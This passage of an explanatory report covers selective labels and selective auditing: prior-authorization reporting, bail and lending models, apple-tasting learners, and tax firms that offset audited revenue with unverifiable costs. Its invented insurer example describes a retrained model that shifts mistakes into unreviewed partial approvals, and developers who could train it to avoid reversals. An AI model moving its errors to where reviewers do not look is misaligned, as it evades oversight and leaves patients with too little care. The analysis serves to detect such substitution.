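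Iowa may offer a test of the second kind when its physician requirement for denials and downgrades takes effect in January 2027. KFF reports that a 2025 law already requires state-regulated insurers to send Iowa some of their prior-authorization data each year. Researchers could compare how insurers' decisions change after the physician requirement begins with how they change in a similar state without one. If the requirement causes substitution, denials should fall and outcomes it does not cover, such as unanswered requests and paperwork dismissals, should increase. The comparison will be possible only if Iowa's data report those outcomes separately.

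The records would have to follow each patient's treatment rather than each request, so that a resubmission does not reset the measured delay. They should show when the doctor first asked for approval, each time the plan asked for more information, how much care the doctor requested, how much the plan approved and paid for, and when the patient was treated or gave up. They would also have to include withdrawn and dismissed requests.

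CMS has begun to collect some of this data. In a pilot program, Medicare Advantage insurers submit data on individual services, with separate sections for coverage decisions and payment decisions (CMS, 2025). The payment section could help reveal lower payments for approved stays. Participation is voluntary, but the Trump administration has said it intends to make more detailed reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year. HHS OIG has recommended going further by collecting a record of every request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. According to KFF, the more detailed data will not be available for several years.

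## Learning when only one decision reveals its outcome: bail and lending

Better reporting could fill most of the gaps in the Medicare Advantage figures, because insurers know how much care they approved and how long they took. No reporting rule could fill the similar gap in bail records. Courts record when a released defendant misses a hearing, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up, so a judge who jails someone unnecessarily never finds out.

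These records have selective labels, since they contain the true outcome only for defendants whom judges released. A model trained on them can repeat the same errors indefinitely, even if nobody benefits. An investigator who finds errors accumulating in an unreviewed class therefore has to consider selective labels as a possible cause, as well as substitution.

### What jailed defendants would have done

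*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) described this difficulty for machine learning, with bail as its main example. Medical researchers already knew it as verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. Lending differs from diagnosis because an applicant who never gets a loan has no repayment to discover, while a patient whose diagnosis is never confirmed still either has the disease or doesn't. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also draws this distinction.

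*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail as involving two decisions. A judge decides whether to set bail and at what amount, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. Some defendants stay in jail because they are poor, whatever the judge thought of their risk, so their outcomes are missing too.

Jailed defendants may not have behaved like released ones with similar files, because judges see things in court that the files omit. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Half of them arrive with relatives who promise to bring them back, and 10 percent of this group would miss a court date if released. The other half come alone, and 50 percent of them would miss one. The judge releases the first hundred and jails the rest. A model trained on the outcomes would predict that 10 percent of defendants with this file miss court. If the court released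 all 200, 60 of them, or 30 percent, would fail to appear. Collecting more files from the same judge would make the model more confident in its 10 percent estimate without correcting it.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the judge reacts to something irrelevant, such as a sullen manner, the jailed defendants may be no riskier than the released ones.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained only on released defendants estimates how likely a defendant is to fail given that a judge thought release was safe, but its users want that estimate for all defendants.

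Statisticians often correct for skewed samples by weighting. If judges released one in ten defendants of a certain kind, each released defendant counts ten times. This works only if the judges had no relevant private information and every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Weighting cannot correct for a group in which no one was released. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

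For such groups, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, developers enter that decision in the data as if it were the true outcome. They tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports to investigate, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. The records show whether a child was placed outside the home within two years, but only for investigated reports. Adding the staff's confident decisions made no difference to the model's overall performance, probably because staff were rarely confident in rejecting a report. In a partly simulated version with many confident rejections, the model trained only on investigated cases did much worse than the one that also used the staff's decisions, but only tests that included the rejected cases showed this. The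 method would also copy any prejudice the staff shared, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

Missing outcomes also affect checks for discrimination. A lender can compare approval rates between two groups without knowing who would have repaid, but it cannot compare how many creditworthy people it turned away in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* calls measuring only the approved borrowers the naive approach.

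### The range of possible outcomes

Even without assumptions about the jailed defendants, the records limit what the failure rate could be if everyone were released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those miss a court date. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 jailed defendants would also have missed one if released, so the total would have been between 140 and 440, a failure rate of 14 to 44 percent.

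This range is 30 percentage points wide, equal to the share of outcomes that are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the general method to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989. The statistician William Cochran had used similar worst-case limits for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). More cases do not narrow the range, so a court with a million defendants and the same release rate would still have a range of 30 points.

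Assumptions narrow the range but make the result less credible. If the jailed defendants would have failed at the same rate as the released ones, the answer is exactly 20 percent. A weaker assumption is that judges have some skill at their job, so the jailed defendants would have failed at least as often as the released ones. That gives a range of 20 to 44 percent.

Most reforms would release a few more people rather than everybody, which makes their effects easier to assess. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) considers a quota that makes judges release more defendants. Unless judges are badly wrong about risk, the newly released should be riskier on average than those already free but safer than those who remain in jail. If the quota frees 100 more defendants in the example, between 20 and 100 of them would miss court, so the failure rate among all 800 released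 would be between 20 and 30 percent.

### Testing strict rules on lenient judges' cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method, called contraction, to evaluate some rules without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. It works because some judges release more people than others.

Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss a court date. The stricter judge releases 700, of whom 126 miss one. To test an algorithm at the stricter judge's release rate, researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's estimate of risk and remove the riskiest 200. The court knows whether each of the remaining 700 missed a court date. If 98 did, the algorithm's choices would have resulted in 28 fewer defendants missing court than the stricter judge's, with the same number of people in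 jail.

Contraction works even if judges act on information that the files omit, but only if the court assigns cases at random. Otherwise, the two groups of defendants may differ. Judges must also vary in leniency, and the most lenient ones need enough cases for a reliable count. The method cannot test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge. In this example, no judge released 950 defendants, so the results of releasing that many are unknown.

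Another limitation is that the test treats the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed as jailed, even if the algorithm would have released them. It therefore measures the algorithm and that judge together. If the judge used good private information to pick those 100, the algorithm gets some of the credit.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used contraction in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), along with simulations, to study bail in New York City. Their data came from arrests between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. This finding is fairly secure because it concerns people whose outcomes the court recorded. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to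 41.9 percent without increasing crime. (Crime in these figures includes missing a court date.)

The simulation's results are less certain than the finding about the riskiest defendants, because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released, using released defendants with similar records, though they also tested how much the results depended on these estimates. New York has since ended cash bail for most lower-level charges, so the figures come from a system that has changed.

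Later work has questioned whether the judges were making mistakes. A judge who seems to predict badly may know something that the files omit, or may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as the defendant's job. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, set out the conditions under which researchers can distinguish mistaken predictions from these alternatives, and estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic mistakes. This supports the claim that algorithms could help with some judges' decisions, but not the stronger claim that they should replace judges in general. The objection about other goals is weaker in New York than it might be elsewhere, because judges there were supposed to decide on the risk of failure to appear (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes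 in New York City Pretrial Data*).

Kleinberg and colleagues also reported that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Reducing these disparities does not rule out discrimination. According to later estimates for New York City, a sophisticated algorithm can discriminate against Black defendants even if its training data leave out race.

Newer methods relax some of contraction's requirements. Chen, Li and Mao's *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025) uses differences between decision-makers to calculate a model's error rate for the whole population when certain conditions hold, and to bound it otherwise. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range when judges know more than the files contain. An exact figure requires the same two assumptions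 as weighting.

### How a learner gets stuck

So far, judges have made the decisions and the model has only learned from them. The problem gets worse when the model makes the decisions itself, because its errors then determine what data it gets next.

*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) introduced the problem of a learner that finds out only about the apples it tastes. A lender is in the same position, because it learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it turned away would have. Suppose a bank lends to a new group of customers who bring an average profit of 20 dollars per loan, with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. After 25 loans, the average profit so far has a standard error of 20 dollars, so there is about a 16 percent chance that it is negative. If it is negative and the bank always follows its current best estimate, the bank will stop lending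 to the group, get no more data, and never correct the estimate.

The opposite error corrects itself. If the customers are unprofitable but the first 25 happen to repay, the bank keeps lending and discovers its mistake when it loses money. Over time, the learner corrects its wrong acceptances but not its wrong rejections.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves a general version of this result. In its example, one applicant in ten belongs to a group whose characteristics have nothing in common with everyone else's, so lending to the others provides no information about the group. If the group is only slightly above the cut-off, the learner has a constant chance of rejecting it permanently, and its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of applicants. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* defines a task as learnable only if mistakes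 grow more slowly than that.

Retraining can make a model worse even without bad luck. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which this happens with unlimited data and no change in anyone's behaviour. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, and 90 percent are type A and 10 percent type B. The model has one adjustable setting, from zero to some maximum, that controls how strongly it favours type B. With outcomes for every applicant, the best setting is zero, and the lender approves everyone. If the lender starts at any higher setting, it approves only type B applicants. They all repay, so retraining on them pushes the setting to its maximum. With a maximum of 5, the model ends up giving type A applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying.

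The simplest solution is to accept some cases that the learner would otherwise reject. Jiang and colleagues explain that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's method randomly turns some rejections into acceptances, less often as time passes. For a rough calculation with a fixed rate, suppose there will be 10,000 cases and the learner is wrong about one kind of case that it rejects. If it accepts rejected cases with a probability of 1 percent, it wrongly accepts up to 100 bad ones, and wrongly rejects about 100 good ones before it discovers the error. At 0.1 percent, it wrongly accepts only up to 10 but wrongly rejects about 1,000. At 10 percent, it wrongly accepts up to 1,000 and wrongly rejects about 10. The total is lowest, at about 200, when the probability is one divided by the square root of the number of cases. This is why even good apple tasters' mistakes tend to grow with that square root.

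Random acceptance is awkward for a court or bank, since two people with identical files may get different answers. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) provides the first widely applicable learner that needs no randomness, though it still has to accept doubtful cases to learn about them.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm also avoids randomness. It accepts an applicant if the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cut-off. In the bank example, suppose the estimated profit after 25 loans is minus 10 dollars and the margin is two standard errors, or 40 dollars. The sum is 30 dollars, so the bank keeps lending. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, and the bank stops only if the loans are actually unprofitable. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the algorithm reduced total losses by 37 percent compared with always following the best estimate. On census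 data with a stricter cut-off, the reduction was only 4 percent.

Exploration doesn't always improve results. Jiang and colleagues cite Sculley's study of email spam filters, in which following the best estimate worked better than Helmbold and colleagues' random method. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) cites research showing that a learner that follows its best estimate can do well without deliberate exploration if the cases are varied enough. Accepted cases then resemble the rejected ones closely enough to reveal errors. Lock-in is therefore most likely for people who differ from everyone the lender has already approved.

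A lender that cannot make risky loans can still account for its uncertainty about the applicants it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues train the model on actual outcomes for accepted applicants and on a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones, based on a range for their chance of repaying. They prove that each round of retraining then produces a model within a limited distance of the one that complete data would have produced. For a common type of model, this limit is proportional to the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the average width of the range. If the lender rejects 30 percent and knows nothing about them, the product is 0.3, the same as the width of the range for bail. If it knows that their chance of repaying is between 40 and 80 percent, the product falls to 0.12. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as training on complete data, but its guarantee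 depends on the range being correct.

### When to stop paying for information

How long should a lender keep accepting doubtful applicants? Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, answers this for a group whose members look identical to the lender. A successful loan earns 1 − c, a failed one loses c, and a rejection earns nothing, so lending breaks even when the share of borrowers who repay is c. After n observed loans, the lender estimates this share as p. The value V of the lender's position is then

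V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ × (expected V after one more loan)}.

The first option, to stop lending, is worth zero. The second, to make one more loan, is worth the expected profit from that loan plus the value of what the lender learns from it. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Wei proves that the best policy is to accept the next applicant if p is above a threshold, which starts below c and rises towards it as the lender sees more loans. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the approach to applicants with different characteristics and describes how quickly the threshold rises.

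For example, suppose a repaid loan earns 200 dollars and a default costs 800, so the lender needs 80 percent of borrowers to repay. A group of 1,000 applicants has a repayment rate that is equally likely to be 90 or 50 percent. The average is 70 percent, so each loan loses 100 dollars on average, and a lender that follows its best estimate never makes any. Suppose the lender instead makes ten loans and continues only if at least eight are repaid. The trial costs 1,000 dollars on average, but the lender's expected gain across all 1,000 applicants is still about 37,000 dollars after that cost, because the trial usually reveals which repayment rate the group has.

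Under Wei's optimal policy, the lender may still stop accepting applicants too soon and never learn that it was wrong. This is rational if the lender values future profits less than present ones, because at some point the next loan costs more than its information is worth. If the lender instead cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, it should keep accepting applicants with some positive probability, however bad the evidence looks.

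These calculations count only the decision-maker's gains and losses. A borrower who defaults can suffer lasting damage to their credit record, and a defendant released despite the court's doubts may harm someone. A court may also jail a defendant who would have turned up for trial, because it doesn't know that they would have.

### Applicants who adapt to the test

Applicants can make learning harder by changing how they look on paper. Harris and colleagues study a lender whose applicants can raise their scores slightly without becoming more likely to repay.

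Suppose a lender profits from borrowers whose true score is at least 600, and any applicant can inflate their score by up to 30 points. With a cut-off of 600, the lender would approve people whose true score is as low as 570. With a cut-off of 630, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can still get in, and nobody below 600 can. But the lender can no longer trust the scores of people who land exactly on 630. If applicants inflate their scores no more than they need to, those well above the cut-off have not inflated theirs. Harris and colleagues therefore train their algorithm only on approved applicants whose scores must be genuine.

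The algorithm then has even less to learn from, because rejected applicants have no outcomes and borderline ones have unreliable scores. Over T applicants, its losses relative to the best fixed rule for honest applicants grow roughly with the square root of T. But they depend on a constant of about (1 − δ)⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of attributes and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much applicants can change them. If δ is one half, the constant is about 1,000 for ten attributes and about a million for twenty.

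Their alternative is for the lender to approve everyone for a while. Nobody has a reason to exaggerate during this period, so all the data are genuine. The lender then fixes a rule that allows for later exaggeration. Losses grow faster, in proportion to T to the power of two-thirds instead of the square root of T, but the huge constant disappears. For a million applicants, the two-thirds power is 10,000 and the square root is 1,000. Removing the constant outweighs this tenfold difference unless the number of attributes or the scope for exaggeration is small.

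### An insurer's model that learns from its denials

Health insurers that have clinicians check denials collect the mirror image of a court's or a bank's data. In bail and lending, the decision-maker learns about mistaken acceptances. The insurer learns about mistaken refusals, because reviewers examine those and leave approvals and partial approvals alone. (Tax agencies have a similar problem, since they learn the truth only about returns that they audit.)

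In this invented example, an insurer's model decides 1,000 requests a month, and the mix of requests stays the same. In the first month it denies 200, 80 of them wrongly. It partly approves 150, though 50 of those patients needed everything their doctors asked for. It approves the other 650 in full, including 30 for care the patients didn't need. Clinicians review every denial and, as in the earlier arithmetic, reverse 60 percent of the wrongful ones, approving those requests in full.

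The developers retrain the model on the month's final decisions and treat every uncorrected decision as right. The new model approves requests like the 48 whose denials clinicians corrected. Because it can't perfectly distinguish these from requests that should be denied, it also wrongly approves one request for every four it correctly approves. The developers repeat the process a month later.

| Out of 1,000 requests | First model | After one retraining | After two |
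|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 200 | 140 | 116 |
| Wrongful denials | 80 | 32 | 13 |
| Wrongful denials that clinicians reverse | 48 | 19 | 8 |
| Wrongful partial approvals | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistaken full approvals | 30 | 42 | 47 |
| All mistakes by the model | 160 | 124 | 110 |

Reversals fall by 83 percent, from 48 to 8, while the model's mistakes fall by only 31 percent. Far fewer patients get a wrongful denial, but the record lists the 50 wrongful partial approvals as correct decisions, so the developers train the model to repeat them. Mistaken full approvals increase for the same reason. The insurer has its own incentive to look for those, but not for patients who got too little.

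The clinicians' own errors can also become permanent. Under the table's assumptions, they miss wrongful denials at random and so catch some of the remaining ones the next month. If they always miss the same kind of case, the 32 wrongful denials left after the first retraining will stay, and reversals will drop to zero. The record would then show no mistakes, although the model would still be making 124.

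Leaving unreviewed decisions out of the training data would not solve the problem, because the developers would have only the 200 denied requests to learn from. According to the record, 24 percent of those deserved approval. A model trained on them and applied to all 1,000 requests could easily refuse many that the old model rightly approved. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the reverse problem in bail, where outcomes are known only for defendants who were released.

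Nothing in this example rewards the model for avoiding review. The developers want it to be right, and the clinicians do their job. Wrongful partial approvals persist but do not increase. In substitution, they would increase as denials fell. The developers could cause substitution by training the model to save money with few reversals rather than to copy the final decisions, because clinicians reversed 24 percent of the first month's denials and no partial approvals.

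Counting partial approvals can help tell the two apart, but it can also mislead. If clinicians often replace a denial with a partial approval, a model that copies them will issue more partial approvals without an incentive to do so. A better test is to train two models on the same records, one to copy the final decisions and the other with an added penalty for reversals. If the second model issues more partial approvals on the same new requests, the penalty caused the difference. Clinicians would still have to check a random sample of those partial approvals to estimate how many were wrong.

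## Taxpayers when only some lines of the return are checked

One of the best ways to detect substitution is to compare how the same system handles the same cases with and without a check. Ecuador's tax authority came close to providing that comparison in 2011 and 2012, when it told thousands of firms that they had declared too little revenue on returns they had already filed. Many firms ignored the message. Those that amended their returns reported much more revenue and almost as much in additional costs, so the authority collected only a small part of the tax that the added revenue alone would have brought in.

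### Ecuador's emails about missing revenue

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied the episode in *Dodging the Taxman*, using the authority's own records. Ecuador taxes firms on profit, which is revenue minus costs. To check revenue, the authority added up what other firms said they had bought from each firm, along with card sales, customs data and bank records. It then sent almost 8,000 emails to firms that had declared less than this total, asking them to amend their returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010. Those years were long over, so the firms could change only what they reported, not what they had sold or spent.

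Between 11 and 19 percent of firms amended their returns, depending on the year. Some of the emails never arrived. Firms also had little to fear, because the authority could not prosecute them for failing to amend unless it had delivered a written notice by hand, which was expensive.

Firms apparently declared the revenue they thought the tax authority could prove. The notices about 2009 and 2010 stated how much revenue the authority had found. More than a third of the firms that amended those returns declared exactly that amount, and firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap between their original figure and the authority's. The notices about 2008 mentioned a gap but didn't give its size. Only 6 percent of the firms that amended those returns declared the authority's figure, and firms that raised their reported revenue added 36 cents per dollar of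 the gap.

For every dollar of revenue that firms added, they added 96 cents of costs. Taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of missing revenue. The table shows average changes across all amended returns, including those with unchanged revenue.

| Line of the return | Average change |
|---|---|
| Revenue | +$86,036 |
| Costs | +$80,184 |
| Tax owed | +$1,851 |

The extra tax was not trivial for these firms, whose tax bills had averaged about 11,250 dollars. Firms pay 15 percent of profits to their employees and 25 percent tax on the rest, so if the added revenue had all been taxable profit, each firm would have owed roughly 18,300 dollars more, about ten times the extra tax it actually owed. The notices raised about 2 million dollars in total.

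The notices very likely caused these changes, because firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns, and amendments jumped as soon as the notices went out. It is harder to show that firms added costs because nobody was checking the costs, since a firm that had honestly forgotten to report part of its business would also add both revenue and costs.

Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that explanation. Twenty-eight percent of the firms that received notices had originally declared no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. If firms had forgotten part of an ordinary business, the part they added should have been about as profitable as the part they had already declared, but the two profit rates were unrelated. Firms also tended to add costs that are hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". A comparison with similar firms whose costs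 the authority could also check would be stronger evidence, but Ecuador had no such group.

### Why costs were easy to move

The authority's records of revenue and costs were incomplete, so it could establish only a minimum for each. Firms evade tax by declaring too little revenue or too much in costs, so a minimum is useful for checking revenue but almost useless for checking costs.

Suppose suppliers report selling a firm $300,000 of goods, and the firm claims costs of $400,000. The other $100,000 may be invented, or the firm may have bought from suppliers who did not report the sale. An auditor would have to go through the firm's invoices to find out, and matching records was supposed to avoid that expense. Firms also did not have to submit documents with their amended returns.

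Some of the added costs were probably genuine. In 26 percent of the original returns, firms declared lower costs than the authority's records showed. Underreporting costs raises a firm's tax, but the authority was more likely to audit firms with low profit margins. A firm that wants to declare a small profit looks less suspicious if it also appears to be a small business.

For example, suppose a firm has revenue of 1,000,000 dollars and costs of 800,000, for a true profit of 200,000. It declares revenue of 300,000 and costs of 250,000, for a profit of 50,000. The authority then finds records of 500,000 in revenue. The firm adds the missing 200,000, along with 192,000 in costs, and now declares a profit of 58,000. Its declared costs are now 442,000, well below what it spent, so every cost it added could be genuine. An auditor who looked only for fake invoices would find nothing wrong with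 the amendment, even though the firm still hides 142,000 dollars of profit.

The firm's declared profit margin has fallen from about 17 to 12 percent, which makes an audit somewhat more likely. In Carrillo and colleagues' model, this risk limits the offset. If the chance of an audit rose steeply as margins fell, firms would add fewer costs and pay more tax.

Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments in this position might allow only deductions that are easy to verify. That would close the gap, but a firm with genuine costs that are hard to verify would then pay tax on money it had spent.

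### Card sales in the United States

Since 2011, card companies and payment services such as PayPal have used Form 1099-K to report American businesses' electronic sales to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Each business gets a copy. The form does not cover cash sales or expenses.

Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?*, examined the returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. About 5 percent of them received the form reporting their card sales. Sole proprietors' total declared income did not jump when the forms began, but some businesses responded strongly. Around one recipient in ten declared receipts within 5 percent of the total on the form, as if they had sold almost nothing for cash.

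Slemrod and colleagues compared these businesses with recipients whose card sales were less than half of their declared receipts, and who therefore had little reason to change what they declared. They adjusted for differences in how fast the groups had been growing. In their detailed results, they estimated that businesses declaring exactly the amount on the form increased their declared receipts by 20 percent and their declared expenses by 17 percent, though the figures in their summary are 24 and 13 percent. They found no discernible effect on these businesses' net income.

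As in Ecuador, the increase in costs went mainly into a vague category, here "Other Expenses". About 7 percent of businesses that declared exactly the card total also declared expenses exactly equal to their receipts, leaving no profit to tax, compared with about 1 percent of all recipients.

Businesses could also get around the form by leaving out cash sales. Nail and beauty salons, which probably take a good deal of cash, were the most common businesses among those that declared close to the card total. A salon that takes 60,000 dollars by card and 30,000 in cash can declare 60,000 without contradicting IRS records. Matching the form doesn't prove evasion, though, because an online shop may have no cash sales, and 42 percent of businesses whose forms came only from services like PayPal declared very close to the total.

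Some of the extra expenses may also have been legitimate. The card total can include refunds and sales taxes, which a business may then have to deduct, and some owners may have begun claiming genuine expenses they had not bothered to claim before. Slemrod and colleagues still concluded that much of the increase came from taxpayers taking calculated risks. The form did bring some businesses to the agency's attention, and about 30 percent of the businesses that declared exactly the card total filed a business return because of it.

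In *Using a natural experiment in the taxicab industry*, Adhikari, Alm and colleagues (2022) found a similar offset among taxi drivers without having to pick out businesses by how they responded. Some American cities required taxis to install card readers, so the new form revealed more of drivers' income there than in other cities. After the form arrived, taxi businesses in cities with the requirement declared more receipts than those elsewhere, but their expenses rose by a similar amount and their tax did not change significantly.

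The offset was smaller in a broader group of businesses. Adhikari, Alm and Harris (2021), in *Small Business Tax Compliance under Third-party Reporting*, compared areas with higher and lower use of card payments. Receipts rose modestly where card use was higher, and deductions did not rise significantly. Among partnerships, smaller firms and firms selling to consumers, receipts rose by more and deductions offset part of the increase, so compliance still improved modestly.

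These results are compatible because they describe different taxpayers. Ecuador's authority wrote only to firms that had declared less revenue than its records showed, and those firms had to declare more to satisfy it. The American form went to every business with enough electronic sales, and most of them already declared more than the form reported, so they had no new reason to inflate their expenses. An average over all businesses can therefore show little offsetting even if those that had declared too little offset most of their added revenue with higher expenses.

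The thoroughness of a check may also affect how taxpayers respond. The IRS now conducts many audits by mail, which is cheaper than sending someone in person. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally make taxpayers more compliant afterwards, while mail audits sometimes make them less so. Mail audits usually cover only a few items, so taxpayers may learn which lines the agency ignores. Taxpayers may also conclude that audits are easy to get through.

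### When it is best to check only low reports

Checking only one kind of report can be the best policy. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) showed this for a firm that raises money from an investor. Only the firm knows how well its project has done, unless someone pays for an audit. The firm and the investor agree in advance which results will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay after each result.

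The firm's payment must be the same for all results that nobody audits, because otherwise the firm would always claim the one with the lowest payment. Townsend proved that, under certain assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract audits only results below some level. Ordinary debt works this way, since the firm pays a fixed sum if it can, and outsiders examine its books only if it defaults.

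Suppose a project will return 40, 100 or 160 dollars, each equally likely, and an audit costs 10 dollars. The firm promises to pay the investor 80 dollars. If the project returns only 40, the firm undergoes an audit, and the investor gets the 30 dollars left after paying for it. On average, the investor receives about 63 dollars and 3.33 dollars goes to audits.

Now suppose the firm pays more after each better result. A firm that earned 160 dollars could gain by claiming 100 or 40, so both claims need an audit, and the average cost doubles to 6.67 dollars. A claim of 160 never needs an audit because no firm gains by overstating its earnings, so checking only the lower claims is enough to catch every profitable lie.

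Townsend also noted that this result has a major limitation, because it assumes an audit is either certain or ruled out. Auditing some low claims at random can work better, because the threat of an audit may keep firms honest at less cost.

### An income cut-off for tax audits

In 1985, the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde studied a rule under which the tax agency announces an income cut-off and audits only people who report less than that. According to the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (1986), they found that this raises more revenue at less cost than auditing returns at random.

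In the magazine's account, everyone who reports an income below the cut-off is certain to face an audit. If the agency can also impose penalties, it may not need to audit them all. Suppose a taxpayer hides income on which the tax is X. If there is no audit, the taxpayer saves X. If there is one, the taxpayer pays the tax plus a penalty of f × X. With an audit probability of p, lying does not pay on average if

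p × f ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/(1 + f).

If the penalty equals the tax evaded, f is 1 and the agency has to audit half of the low reports.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 taxpayers, 300 earn 20,000 dollars, 400 earn 40,000 and 300 earn 80,000. The tax rate is 25 percent, and the penalty equals the tax evaded. Taxpayers care only about how much they expect to pay, and they tell the truth if lying would gain them nothing. The agency can afford 150 audits.

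| Audit rule | Audits | Tax and penalties collected |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of all returns, at random | 150 | $3.45 million |
| Half of reports below $40,000 | 150 | $8.5 million |
| Half of reports below $80,000 | 350 | $11.5 million |
| Half of all returns, at random | 500 | $11.5 million |

With 150 random audits, the risk of being audited is so low that everyone reports no income, and the agency collects only from the people it catches. If the agency instead audits only people who report less than 40,000 dollars, the same number of audits brings in more than twice as much. People who earn 20,000 report it truthfully because half of them will be audited, and everyone else reports at least 40,000 to avoid an audit.

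But the people who earn 80,000 dollars have no reason to report more than the cut-off of 40,000. If they report exactly that, as the 400 people who really earn 40,000 do, they each save 10,000 dollars in tax. They then pay 12.5 percent of their income, while everyone else pays 25 percent. This clustering of reports at a threshold is called bunching. It costs the agency 3 million dollars, which it could recover by raising the cut-off to 80,000 dollars if it could afford another 200 audits.

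All 150 audits under the lower cut-off examine honest people and find nothing. The agency will be tempted to audit people who reported exactly 40,000 dollars instead. If it used its 150 audits on them, it would catch about 64 evaders and collect nearly 1.3 million dollars in tax and penalties. But once taxpayers expected this, low reports would carry no risk, and people would go back to reporting nothing. The agency therefore has to keep doing audits that appear to waste money. Paying auditors by how much evasion they uncover would encourage them to abandon the rule.

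### Bunching in Italy

Italy ran a similar scheme, called the Sector Studies, for small businesses. Before a business filed its return, free software from the tax agency calculated how much revenue a business of its kind should have. A business that declared at least this amount was exempt from audits under the scheme, though the agency could still audit it for other reasons.

Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, examined more than 26 million filings from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenues clustered just above the threshold, and the clustering was greater where other measures suggested more evasion. Many businesses still declared more than they needed to. In the paper's model, this happens because hiding income is costly, and increasingly so as the amount grows. A business whose true revenue is far above the threshold therefore hides some of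 it but still declares more than the threshold.

From 2011, Italy gradually extended the scheme's protection in some sectors and promised to pay more attention to businesses below the threshold. Businesses already above the threshold lowered their declarations relative to it, and those below raised theirs. Over six years, revenues in the affected sectors rose by about 12 percent on average and gross profits by 16 percent.

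Profits rose, though they could have stayed flat if businesses had added costs along with revenue, as in Ecuador. The threshold's design may help explain the rise. The software factored a business's operating costs into its expected revenue, so inventing costs could raise the target.

### Which assumptions failed in Ecuador

The case for checking only low reports assumes, among other things, that taxpayers gain by lying in only one direction. This is roughly true of income, which hardly anyone overstates to a tax agency, but not of a return with separate lines for revenue and costs. A firm in Ecuador could save tax by understating revenue or overstating costs, and some firms understated costs to look smaller. Looking for revenue that is too low catches only the first of these.

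The theory also assumes that every report falls on one side of the cut-off or the other. This assumption failed most clearly in Ecuador, where a firm could satisfy the authority's check by declaring the revenue in the notice, then report higher costs to keep its taxable profit almost unchanged. If the authority had instead audited firms that declared low profits, reporting higher costs would have made an audit more likely.

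The same assumption fails in health insurance, where insurers can also delay a request or approve only part of it.

Ecuador's authority also could not commit to enforcing its rule, because it lacked the means to act against the thousands of firms that ignored its emails. This differs from the cut-off example, where the authority abandons worthwhile audits because they find nothing. Stronger enforcement would probably have made more firms amend their returns, but they could still have raised their reported costs.

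An audit in Townsend's model reveals the whole truth, but Ecuador's records showed only some of a firm's revenue. The tax authority needed a full audit to find out whether the firm's reported costs were real. Staff told Carrillo and colleagues that they were following up on these firms, but this required slow, costly in-person audits.

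## Tax agencies that learn from their own audits

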